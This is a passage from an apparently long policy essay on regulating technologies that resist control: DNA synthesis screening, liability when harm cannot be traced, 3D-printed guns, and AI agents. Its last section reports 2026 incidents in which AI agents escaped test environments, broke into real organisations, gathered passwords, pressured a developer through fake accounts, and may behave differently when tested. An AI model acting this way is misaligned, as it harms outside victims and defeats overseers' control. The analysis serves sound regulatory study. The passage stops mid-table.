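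In 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) finally made screening a condition of federal research funding. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers could certify their own compliance. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned starting date as 26 April 2025, with stricter requirements to follow in October 2026. But President Trump had already withdrawn the executive order behind the OSTP framework in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the planned starting date, he signed another order that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

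The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that it was 15 months late. The policy requires suppliers to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test screeners and suppliers rather than rely on their assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

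*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, collects biosecurity specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, although some of its key terms were vague. He also objected that it covers only federally funded researchers. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

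Other governments have proposed broader rules, but few are in force:

| Place | Measure | Who would have to screen | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Issued, with full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Suppliers to private customers as well | Before Congress |
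| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | All suppliers | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | All suppliers | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

None of these measures yet requires a company to screen orders. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* advises American institutions to prepare before the purchasing deadlines. Some older laws do require suppliers to get permission before making or transferring the complete genomes of certain viruses, and export licences before sending some sequences abroad. A company that doesn't check its orders may therefore break these laws without knowing it.

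The EU's proposal has the strongest penalties, up to 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. In the United States, the Senate bill and a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, have support from both parties, but they will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then. The November policy is easier to undo than a law, since a later president can change it, as Trump revised Biden's.

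### How well does screening work?

Zakaria and colleagues report that in a 2024 exercise run from MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers filled risky orders from an organisation that did not exist. They included 12 of the 13 consortium members in the exercise, so membership offered little protection. Screening was voluntary, and the suppliers probably broke no law. The exercise involved a single fictitious buyer, so it doesn't give a general failure rate. It also tested only whether companies would ship the material, and turning that material into a working virus would take much more work. Even so, so many suppliers filled the orders that a few careless firms can't explain the result.

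In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a Microsoft-led team tested whether four screening tools could detect harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. At first, the weakest tool flagged less than a quarter of the redesigned sequences. After the developers patched the software, the tools caught on average about 97 percent of those most likely to keep their harmful function. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second is an average across tools and excludes designs unlikely to work. Detection still clearly improved, and it took months, whereas a regulator would need years to revise a standard.

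Eric Horvitz of Microsoft ran a harder test of four patched tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two could reliably detect redesigned sequences in fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, which is better than the 2024 framework's standard. Upgraded versions of the other two also performed better. Horvitz considers the tools effective but thinks new approaches are urgently needed. Zakaria and colleagues are less reassured, and point out that performance still varies from tool to tool.

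NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a prototype from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function, so that a supplier could recognise them. However, an attacker could avoid the watermark by choosing design software that does not add one.

The screening software appears to be improving faster than suppliers' handling of orders. Good software is no use if a supplier doesn't run it or accepts a customer's false explanation after a match.

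### A chokepoint and how it erodes

A chokepoint is a scarce input or a small group of suppliers through which someone can control a technology. Refineries were the chokepoint for leaded petrol.

Anyone can copy a genome from a public database, but the sequence can't infect anyone until someone makes the physical molecule. This takes specialised equipment, and most laboratories have found it easier to order DNA from a company than to make it themselves. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the key point for intercepting misuse. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, compared synthesis with more than 200 other physical chokepoints before deciding to invest more in screening.

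However, there are many suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey of more than 700 worldwide, only 69 of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Others may screen without saying so, and the 69 probably account for far more than a tenth of sales, because most large suppliers screen and small ones are less consistent. But market share is a poor measure of safety, since an attacker needs only one willing seller.

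*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screen and 90 percent of those catch a dangerous order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random will fail 72 percent of the time and risk a visit from the police, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen will never fail. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants companies and governments to keep buyers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through.

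Competition makes the gap harder to close. A supplier that skips screening can sell more cheaply and deliver sooner, so it takes customers from suppliers that pay for the checks. This helps explain why major American suppliers have asked Congress to regulate the whole market. They may also want protection from smaller competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly designed rule could provide it, because large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. They suggest that independent screening services and public NIST standards would help, because a small supplier could then buy screening instead of developing its own.

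Many sellers also operate outside any one government's jurisdiction. China has no national screening policy, although its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the consortium. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported that the companies they bought from did little or no screening. The United States has some influence over foreign sellers because American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule for the entire American market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to sell there. Suppliers with no American customers would not have that incentive to comply.

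Benchtop synthesisers could do more lasting damage to screening because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. The November policy requires new machines sold to federally funded laboratories to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, points out that the requirement does not cover the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old models but does not oblige them to.

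Replacing a few thousand machines would be much easier than retrieving a file that people have copied. Machines wear out, and they need servicing and a supply of chemicals. The geneticist George Church proposed licensing both the instruments and the chemicals in 2004, when regulators would have had far fewer owners to license.

### Beyond the courts, within reach of a rule

The scores below are for a deliberate epidemic, and not for other harms that DNA suppliers may cause.

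| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of diffusion | Medium | The capability has spread over more than twenty years, but benchtop machines and AI design tools are shortening the time left to respond |
| Irreversibility | High | Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading widely |
| Attribution | High | Investigators may be unable to show who released it, or even that anyone did |
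| Agency | Low | A pathogen multiplies and mutates but pursues no goal |

It can be hard to find out who carried out a biological attack. After the anthrax letters of 2001, investigators had the envelopes, postmarks and powder, but the FBI took almost seven years to identify its suspect, a government scientist who died before prosecutors could charge him. A contagious disease would leave fewer clues, because most victims would have caught it from other victims. Scientists still disagree about how the Covid-19 pandemic began.

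Lawsuits and criminal penalties, which come after the harm, would be weak safeguards even if the culprit were known, because no attacker or DNA supplier could pay for the damage from a pandemic and prison does not deter someone who expects to die.

An agency that acts before an attack is in a much better position than courts or insurers. It doesn't need to know who the attacker is, because screening applies to every order. It also doesn't need to predict how a pathogen will behave, because a pathogen can't respond to the rule. Screening is a well-defined precaution, like pasteurising milk, and companies have done it for two decades. A fairly simple rule can therefore make a harm less likely even when courts and insurers can't deal with it.

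Such a rule has two features of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts sales because of a harm nobody has seen, and it burdens thousands of honest customers. But the burden is light. If screening cost 1 percent of sales, the world would spend about $60 million a year on it. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world economy about $12.5 trillion by 2024. Screening would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by about 5 in a million, before counting any deaths. The 1 percent is an assumption, but even at 10 percent the required reduction would be just 5 in 100,000. Screening also preserves option value, because research can continue while governments learn more about the threat.

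Screening cannot make an attack impossible. Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

The advisory board recommended a funding condition in December 2006, but the present one takes full effect in October 2027, nearly 21 years later, even though the rule is cheap and most of the industry supports it. Part of the reason for the delay was scientific. In 2010 a National Academies study concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous. This was a good reason not to require screening for unknown threats, but it hardly applied to known ones, because lists of regulated pathogens already existed and the better suppliers were using them.

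The absence of victims probably mattered more. Car safety laws followed tens of thousands of deaths a year, but legislators have faced no pressure from families of people killed by synthetic DNA. Voluntary guidance also seemed to work, since a 2015 review found that most suppliers followed it, and the MIT exercise did not come until nine years later. After that, the delay was mainly political, as one administration withdrew another's order and then missed its own deadline. Most of those 21 years were neglect, if the test is whether a willing and well-funded agency could have acted in time. Laboratories kept buying benchtop machines throughout, and the new policy does not cover the ones they already own.

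## What happens when harm cannot be traced, as with 3D-printed guns?

Investigators may never learn who released a virus, and they often cannot tell who made a gun found at a crime scene. A person who expects to stay unknown has little to fear from a lawsuit, and so has less incentive to be careful.

### The price of staying hidden

Suppose a firm will do $10 million of harm unless it spends $1 million on a precaution. If the victims always sued and won, the firm would spend the money. If the harm reaches court only 5 percent of the time, the firm expects to pay 0.05 × $10 million = $0.5 million, so skipping the precaution is cheaper.

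Courts could make up for the missing lawsuits by multiplying the damages in the cases they do hear. The right multiplier is 1/0.05 = 20. The firm would then face a 5 percent chance of paying $200 million, so its expected payment would be $10 million, equal to the harm. Doubling the damages would be just enough to justify this precaution, but only the full multiplier gives the firm a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

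However, a firm with $10 million cannot pay $200 million. It can lose at most $10 million, so its expected payment is back to 0.05 × $10 million = $0.5 million. The firm could have paid for the harm in full if its victims had always sued. It becomes judgment-proof only because the court must also charge it for the times it escaped liability. It would need at least $20 million before the threat of a lawsuit made the precaution worthwhile. The US Constitution also limits the multiplier. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation.

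Some injurers can't pay for even a single accident. In his 1986 paper, Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who may be liable for $100,000 and who will treat that liability as if it were only $30,000. Such people take too little care, and they also take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to bear the whole cost. For example, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

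The problem is milder under the negligence rule. Suppose the man with $30,000 could spend $4,000 to cut the chance of the $100,000 accident from 20 to 10 percent. The precaution prevents $10,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability it saves him only 10 percent of $30,000, or $3,000, so he doesn't take it. Under the negligence rule he owes nothing if he takes the precaution, so it saves him 20 percent of $30,000, or $6,000, and he takes it. But if victims can sue only half the time, the saving drops to $3,000 and he doesn't take it.

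### Why the trail goes cold

Sometimes one person caused the harm but nobody can find out who, as when an arsonist sets a fire unseen. Better detective work may identify the person, and so may a record made before the crime, such as a number plate or a serial number.

In other cases the causes are known, but there are too many, as when car exhaust leaves lead in a child's blood. Finding every driver who contributed would not help a court much, because each would owe a few cents.

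Harm may also show up only in statistics. Imagine a town that would normally have 100 cases of a certain cancer in ten years but has 120 after a factory opens. The factory caused about 20 of them, but nobody can say which. Each patient has a one in six chance of being one of the 20. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 120 patients would lose. If there had been 250 cases, each patient's chance would be 60 percent, and a court that accepted the statistics would make the factory pay for all 250, including 100 it did not cause. Awarding each of the 120 patients one-sixth of their loss would make the factory pay the right total, but courts seldom do this.

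### Market shares, intermediaries and insurance

Courts have a partial remedy for cases with several possible culprits. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, and some daughters exposed to it in the womb developed cancer as young women. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could prove which company's pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed a daughter to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug and to collect from each in proportion to its sales. A company with a tenth of the market pays a tenth of every award, so its total payments roughly match the harm it caused.

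Market-share liability requires known manufacturers that sell much the same product. New York's highest court refused in 2001 to apply it to handguns, because guns differ from one another and manufacturers had sold them in different ways. Guns that people make at home have no market shares by which a court could divide liability.

When the culprit is unknown, a legislature can instead impose duties on a business that the culprit must use. American gun dealers must check each buyer's background and record the gun's serial number, which lets police trace a weapon from its manufacturer to its first buyer. These duties stop some sales and make later crimes easier to solve. They also burden every honest customer, and they fail once the culprit can get a gun without a dealer.

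Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of money. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70 percent of his premium would go toward losses he would never have had to pay himself, so he may reasonably buy none. Requiring him to buy it gives him a reason to consider the whole $100,000 loss, as long as the insurer can observe how careful he is. Insurance does not make up for the missing lawsuits, though. An insurer bases its premium on what it expects to pay, which is still $0.5 million for the firm with a 5 percent chance of being sued. In principle, a government could multiply damages by 20 and require $200 million of cover, but some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages.

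*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a way to predict whether insurance will make customers safer or more careless. An insurer reduces harm overall only if its efforts to reduce risk more than make up for the carelessness that coverage encourages. The first step is to look for reasons a firm would be too careless without insurance. It may be unable to pay for the harm, it may be racing a competitor, it may expect a government bailout, or its managers may be too optimistic. The stronger these distortions are, the more an insurer could help.

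The second step is to ask whether the insurer will do so. It can leave part of each loss with the customer, match premiums to risk, inspect firms, refuse cover to those that ignore safety rules, and pay for safety research. Whether it does depends on who the customers are, what kind of risk they pose, what kind of company the insurer is and how the market works. Critics have documented insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or that rewarded firms for superficial compliance and for hiding information.

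Trout argues that insurers add little where the risks are small or where the victims are a firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. He expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophes that injure other people, because that is where market pressure is weakest and managers are most likely to misjudge the danger. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, though the company did not pay for the research. The argument is plausible, but it depends on attribution. If nobody can trace a loss to an insured firm, the loss never becomes a claim, and the insurer saves no money by preventing it.

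Most of these remedies do not work against a person who makes a gun at home to commit a crime. He usually cannot pay compensation for a death, and liability policies generally exclude deliberate harm. San Jose, California, has required gun owners to carry liability insurance since 2023, but only for accidents.

### The Liberator

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic, single-shot pistol that people can make with a 3D printer. Within days, the US State Department ordered the organisation to take the files down, saying that posting them might amount to exporting weapons without a licence. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies were circulating on other sites.

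The legal fight over publication has gone on ever since. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide…* (2026) reports that the Justice Department agreed in 2018 to let the company publish its designs, and that a federal judge declared the agreement illegal in 2019. Also in 2018, New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop, and the state's legislature made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article from a University of Richmond law journal.

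Defense Distributed argued that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company in February 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The court accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not offered enough facts to show that its own files were expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026). Code that only makes a machine do something would not be protected. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness. The Court has told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, 2026).

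If New Jersey wins, states will be able to punish people who openly distribute the files, but they could not retrieve the copies made since 2013, which anyone can send by email or encrypted message or keep on a memory stick.

### Serial numbers for kits

Most of the untraceable guns that police found in the 2010s probably came from kits. Companies sold these kits without serial numbers or background checks, arguing that the main part was unfinished and so was not yet a gun. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treated many of these kits and parts as firearms. Sellers had to get licences, add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks on buyers.

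The Supreme Court upheld the rule by 7 votes to 2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), but decided only that the Gun Control Act of 1968 gave the agency the power to regulate at least some kits. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, held that key provisions of the rule violate the Constitution. TechSpot reports that he found them too vague, because the agency weighs eight factors to decide whether someone could readily finish a part, and a seller cannot predict the result. He also found that the provisions conflict with a long American tradition of making one's own guns. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, calls the ruling a narrow but important win. The ruling protects Defense Distributed and current and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, so the exemption could grow as people join.

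Even where it applies, the federal rule is aimed at businesses. The ATF says that people may still make a detectable gun for their own use, with a printer or other tools, and that they generally do not need to give it a serial number. Someone who prints the main part at home has not bought a kit, so there is no seller for the rule to regulate.

The data do not show how many people print guns. Police recovered and reported about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to *First-of-its-kind law in New York…* (Lieb, 2026). These counts do not separate printed guns from those made from kits, and they leave out guns that nobody recovers. Part of the increase may also reflect police departments learning to recognise and report such weapons.

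More recent figures from California, however, show a decline. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) reports that, according to the governor's office, the number of these guns recovered in crimes fell 17 percent in 2025 and 37 percent since 2021. Rules and lawsuits against kit sellers may have contributed. In 2023 Polymer80, a leading seller, agreed to pay $5 million to settle a case brought by Los Angeles and to stop selling kits without serial numbers in California. But gun homicides in the state also fell 19 percent in 2025, so that year's drop in recovered untraceable guns may only reflect a drop in crime.

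### The state laws of 2026

Several states tightened their laws in 2026, and States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* describes most of the changes. The laws apply at different points between the design file and the finished gun.

| State | What the 2026 law does |
|---|---|
| Maine | Bans the sale of guns without serial numbers and requires numbers on privately made ones |
| Virginia | Bans making, selling or possessing guns without serial numbers, including unfinished parts |
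| Colorado | Bans printing guns, unfinished gun parts, large magazines and rapid-fire devices |
| Washington | Bans using printers and computer-controlled milling machines to make certain guns, and restricts the files |
| New Jersey | Bans unlicensed people from possessing the files |
| New York | Requires new printers to block gun parts, if this proves feasible |
| California | Requires new printers to block guns, once a technical standard exists |

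Police can usually enforce a ban on making or owning a gun only after they find one. New York and California targeted 3D printers because their manufacturers are easy to identify and can act before anyone makes a gun. New York's law requires software that compares each design with a database of known gun parts and refuses to print anything too similar. The requirement begins in 2029, or later if a panel of experts decides the technology is not ready, and a seller who ignores it faces a $5,000 fine for each product. According to Farrar's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, the law also makes it a felony to manufacture an untraceable gun, or to distribute the files without the necessary licences.

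California's law, signed in September 2026, may never take full effect. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that legislators removed two provisions from an earlier version, which would have banned the sale of printers without blocking software from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the requirements depend on ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishing a standard that shows blocking is feasible. The state's justice department then has up to two years to issue its own requirements, and manufacturers have another year to comply. If the department finds a standard in July 2027 and uses all of its time, manufacturers must comply from July 2030. If there is still no standard in July 2029, the department can stop checking for one.

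Morales (2026) notes in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that the law exempts existing machines. People may keep using their printers, although the text appears to forbid reselling them after the duty begins. An industry association quoted by Lieb estimates that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Replacing them would be a much larger job than replacing old DNA synthesisers.

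California is also placing duties on other suppliers. From July 2027, most buyers of gun barrels will have to pass an eligibility check, and dealers will have to report the sale (California Department of Justice, 2025). State law already forbids knowingly or recklessly helping others make guns illegally (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). In October, San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes the plastic filament used in 3D printers, over its marketing ties to printed guns (Edwards, 2026, writing for a gun-rights site). Controlling filament sales is a poor way to prevent gun printing, because nearly all filament goes into harmless objects and sellers cannot tell which customers will print guns.

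### Can software recognise a gun part?

Physna, which sells shape-comparison software, told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this use. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports the New York and California measures but said they are "not going to work" because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that reliable detection is impossible because gun parts often have the same shape as harmless objects, and that California's standard will never arrive.

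Mistakes are a serious problem because gun parts are surely such a tiny share of what people print that even a low error rate would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 printed objects is a gun part, and that the software catches 95 percent of gun parts and wrongly refuses 1 percent of everything else. In a million print jobs, it would stop 95 gun parts and refuse nearly 10,000 harmless objects, such as pipes and wall hooks. A DNA supplier has the same difficulty and asks an expert to review each match. With a home printer, there is no expert to review matches, and the person trying to get around the software owns the machine.

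Stevenson is probably right that no software will catch every design, but the laws could still do some good. Farrar explains that supporters are counting on inconvenience to discourage most people who might otherwise print a gun. That seems plausible for a teenager with a new printer and a downloaded file, but much less so for a dealer who prints guns to sell and can keep using an old machine. There is no good evidence yet on how many offenders fall into each group.

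Screening software also examines everything people print. If it sends designs to a company's servers, the company may see inventions and artworks that their owners want to keep private. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised this risk with Lieb. Opponents also fear that governments or companies will later use the same system to block spare parts, fan art or protest symbols. Bans on sharing files could expose journalists and researchers to prosecution, though California exempts people who share files solely to develop and maintain blocking technology.

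Gun-rights groups object that the Constitution protects making a gun as well as owning one. Judge O'Connor's reading of history supports them, although it does not bind courts in New York or California. The objection is strongest where home gunmaking is legal, because the software would also stop lawful owners from making guns. Where a state has already banned printed guns, the courts would first have to decide whether that ban is valid.

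### Failed control and limited damage

The scores below are for printed guns reaching people who may not legally own one.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of diffusion | Medium | The first files escaped within days, but affordable printers took years to spread and several states legislated in that time |
| Irreversibility | High | Nobody can withdraw the files |
| Attribution | High | A gun without a serial number seldom leads police to the person who made or supplied it |
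| Agency | Low | A gun or a printer pursues no goals |

Shootings with these guns would score only medium on attribution, because police have other ways to find a killer. Police say that whoever killed the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in December 2024 probably used a printed gun, and they arrested a suspect five days later. Forensic scientists may also get better at tracing the guns themselves. An Australian-led study described by States Newsroom found that some filaments have distinctive chemical signatures. These might link several guns to one source, although finding the maker would still require a record of who bought the filament.

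Governments have lost control of the design files for printed guns and have only limited control over who makes the guns. Even so, the damage has stayed within what Americans tolerate from guns in general. From 2017 to 2023, federal authorities traced about 92,700 suspected privately made guns and linked 1,692 of them to homicide offences, or about 240 a year. Roughly 120,000 people died in gun homicides in the United States in that period. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because police do not trace every gun and one gun can kill several people. But printed guns are only some of the 1,692, so they probably account for a small share of gun homicides.

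One reason is that Americans already own around 400 million guns, and a person who cannot buy one legally can often steal one or buy it on the street. 3D printing therefore adds less danger in the United States than it would in a country with few guns. In Japan, where shootings are extremely rare, a man killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 with a homemade gun, though not a 3D-printed one. A single assassination can do political damage that the number of deaths does not reflect.

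The other reason is that one person with a gun can do only a limited amount of harm before somebody stops him. The total harm grows roughly with the number of offenders, and police can reduce that number by arresting people after each crime. Ordinary institutions can therefore limit the harm even though they can't remove its cause. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter laws, thinks it's wrong to wait for shootings before acting, and people who give more weight to each death may reasonably agree. Printed devices that turn a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun strengthen the case for acting early, because they raise the number of people one attacker can kill. If the files described a weapon that could kill a million people, arresting the first person to use it would be too late to prevent those deaths.

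## What changes when the technology itself can act?

An AI agent is software that receives a goal from a person and chooses its own steps towards it, such as searching the web or writing and running programs. By contrast, a 3D printer makes only the part its owner chose, and a virus spreads without aiming at anything. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, broke into the computers of organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Most regulation works by influencing the people whose decisions cause harm, and this becomes harder as machines make more of those decisions.

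### Why regulation needs a human decision

Suppose a travel firm uses an AI agent to get refunds for customers who cancel flights. Airlines refund people who are ill, so the agent starts submitting forged doctors' letters, although nobody at the firm asked it to.

A court deciding whether the firm was negligent would ask whether a reasonable firm would have foreseen this kind of harm. A manager who pays staff a commission on each refund can foresee some cheating, because people are known to cheat for commission. An agent may try far more methods, including some the manager has never heard of. But a firm has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, so this problem would shrink once the first forgeries were reported and every firm with a refund agent had been warned.

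Fraud requires intent, so somebody must know the letter is false. An employee who forged it would know, but if software forged it, the firm's managers may not, and a prosecutor cannot charge software. The managers might be guilty if they suspected forgery and chose not to check, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Otherwise there may be no one to prosecute, although the airline has lost the same amount of money.

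An employee would also fear dismissal or prison. The agent has no salary or freedom to lose, so a penalty can change its behaviour only by changing what people do with it. The threat of damages normally makes a firm spend more on preventing harm, but if nobody knows how to train the agent not to forge letters, extra spending achieves little and the firm can only use the agent less. Suppose the agent earns the firm $50,000 a year and has a 10 percent yearly chance of doing $200,000 of harm. Expected damages are $20,000 a year, so the firm keeps using it. If the chance were 30 percent, expected damages would be $60,000 and the firm would switch it off. Liability can still work this way, but only if the firm can roughly estimate the chance of harm.

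A technology that can act weakens inspection more than any other regulatory tool. An inspector who tests ten heaters can assume that the eleventh will behave like them, because a heater works the same way in a laboratory as in a bedroom. But an agent that can tell a test from a real booking might forge letters only for real bookings. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, so prosecutors had people to charge when the fraud came out in 2015. An AI system might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

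### Spreading, unpredictability and adaptation

People who call a technology "out of control" may mean that it spreads by itself, acts unpredictably, or adapts to rules and tests. These properties cause different problems, and a technology can have one without the others.

Cane toads spread by themselves. The criteria of speed and irreversibility already cover this, because spreading makes a harm faster and harder to reverse. A casino regulator cannot predict a single spin of a roulette wheel but can test the wheel over thousands of spins, because the odds stay the same. An insurer can price an unpredictable risk for the same reason.

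The main reason to treat agency as a separate criterion is that a system that can act may adapt, so test results may no longer show what happens in normal use. Rats that survive a fast-acting poison, for example, learn to avoid the bait, so a poison that works well in its first week may fail in its second. A regulator can respond with surprise checks, monitoring of real use, and limits on what the system can reach.

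### Tigers, employees, companies and a worm

Under the common law, anyone who keeps a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage. Dog owners traditionally faced the same strict liability only if they knew their dog was dangerous. The rule for tigers suits AI agents in one respect, because a victim does not have to prove the keeper was careless. But it usually covers only the kind of harm that makes the animal dangerous, such as a mauling, and there is no settled list of such harms for a general-purpose agent.

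A California law reflects part of this reasoning. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the law is less strict than the rule for tigers.

Employers pay for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, even wrongs the employer had forbidden. This rule fits the forged letters well, because the agent was doing the firm's business by a forbidden method. It fits less well when an agent abandons its task, because an English judge ruled in 1834 that a master does not pay for a servant who is "on a frolic of his own". Employees also risk their own money and careers, so they too have a reason to prevent harm.

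A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and pay fines. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers might use that status to escape liability. Courts can collect damages from a company's assets and send its directors to prison, but they could not collect damages from an AI system that had legal personality and no money.

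The closest precedent in computing is a worm, or self-copying program, that Robert Tappan Morris released in November 1988 while a student at Cornell University. He wanted it to spread quietly, but it copied itself far more often than he expected and disabled about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter computers without permission, but not that he meant to do damage. A court can therefore punish a person for deciding to start an unpredictable process. But Morris intended the break-ins, and there is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic did. His worm also followed fixed instructions, so experts could analyse it and stop it within days.

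### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, running them with reduced safeguards in environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models reached the internet anyway, compromised some of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

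The agents were mainly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion continued. Some agents left their assigned tasks to gather passwords and access for the group, which a defence lawyer might compare to an employee acting outside the scope of the job. OpenAI describes the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

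California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents, which the state called foreseeable. According to the complaint, the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026). Security experts cited by Fortune (2026) say that nobody can predict every move of such systems. The attack could still have been foreseeable, because a court does not require a company to predict every move. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team had seen agents use the internet without permission.

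After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found no sign that any model had tried to escape or had pursued a goal of its own.

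The models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. The oldest continued, another reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. This behaviour was unpredictable, but it was not adaptation to a rule, and checking the connection would probably have prevented it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

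The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had similar trouble with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in tests where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

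### Was there anyone to sue?

Each incident had at least one identifiable organisation behind it, but the victims could not always have found it by themselves.

| Incident | Who was responsible for the test | How the source came to light |
|---|---|---|
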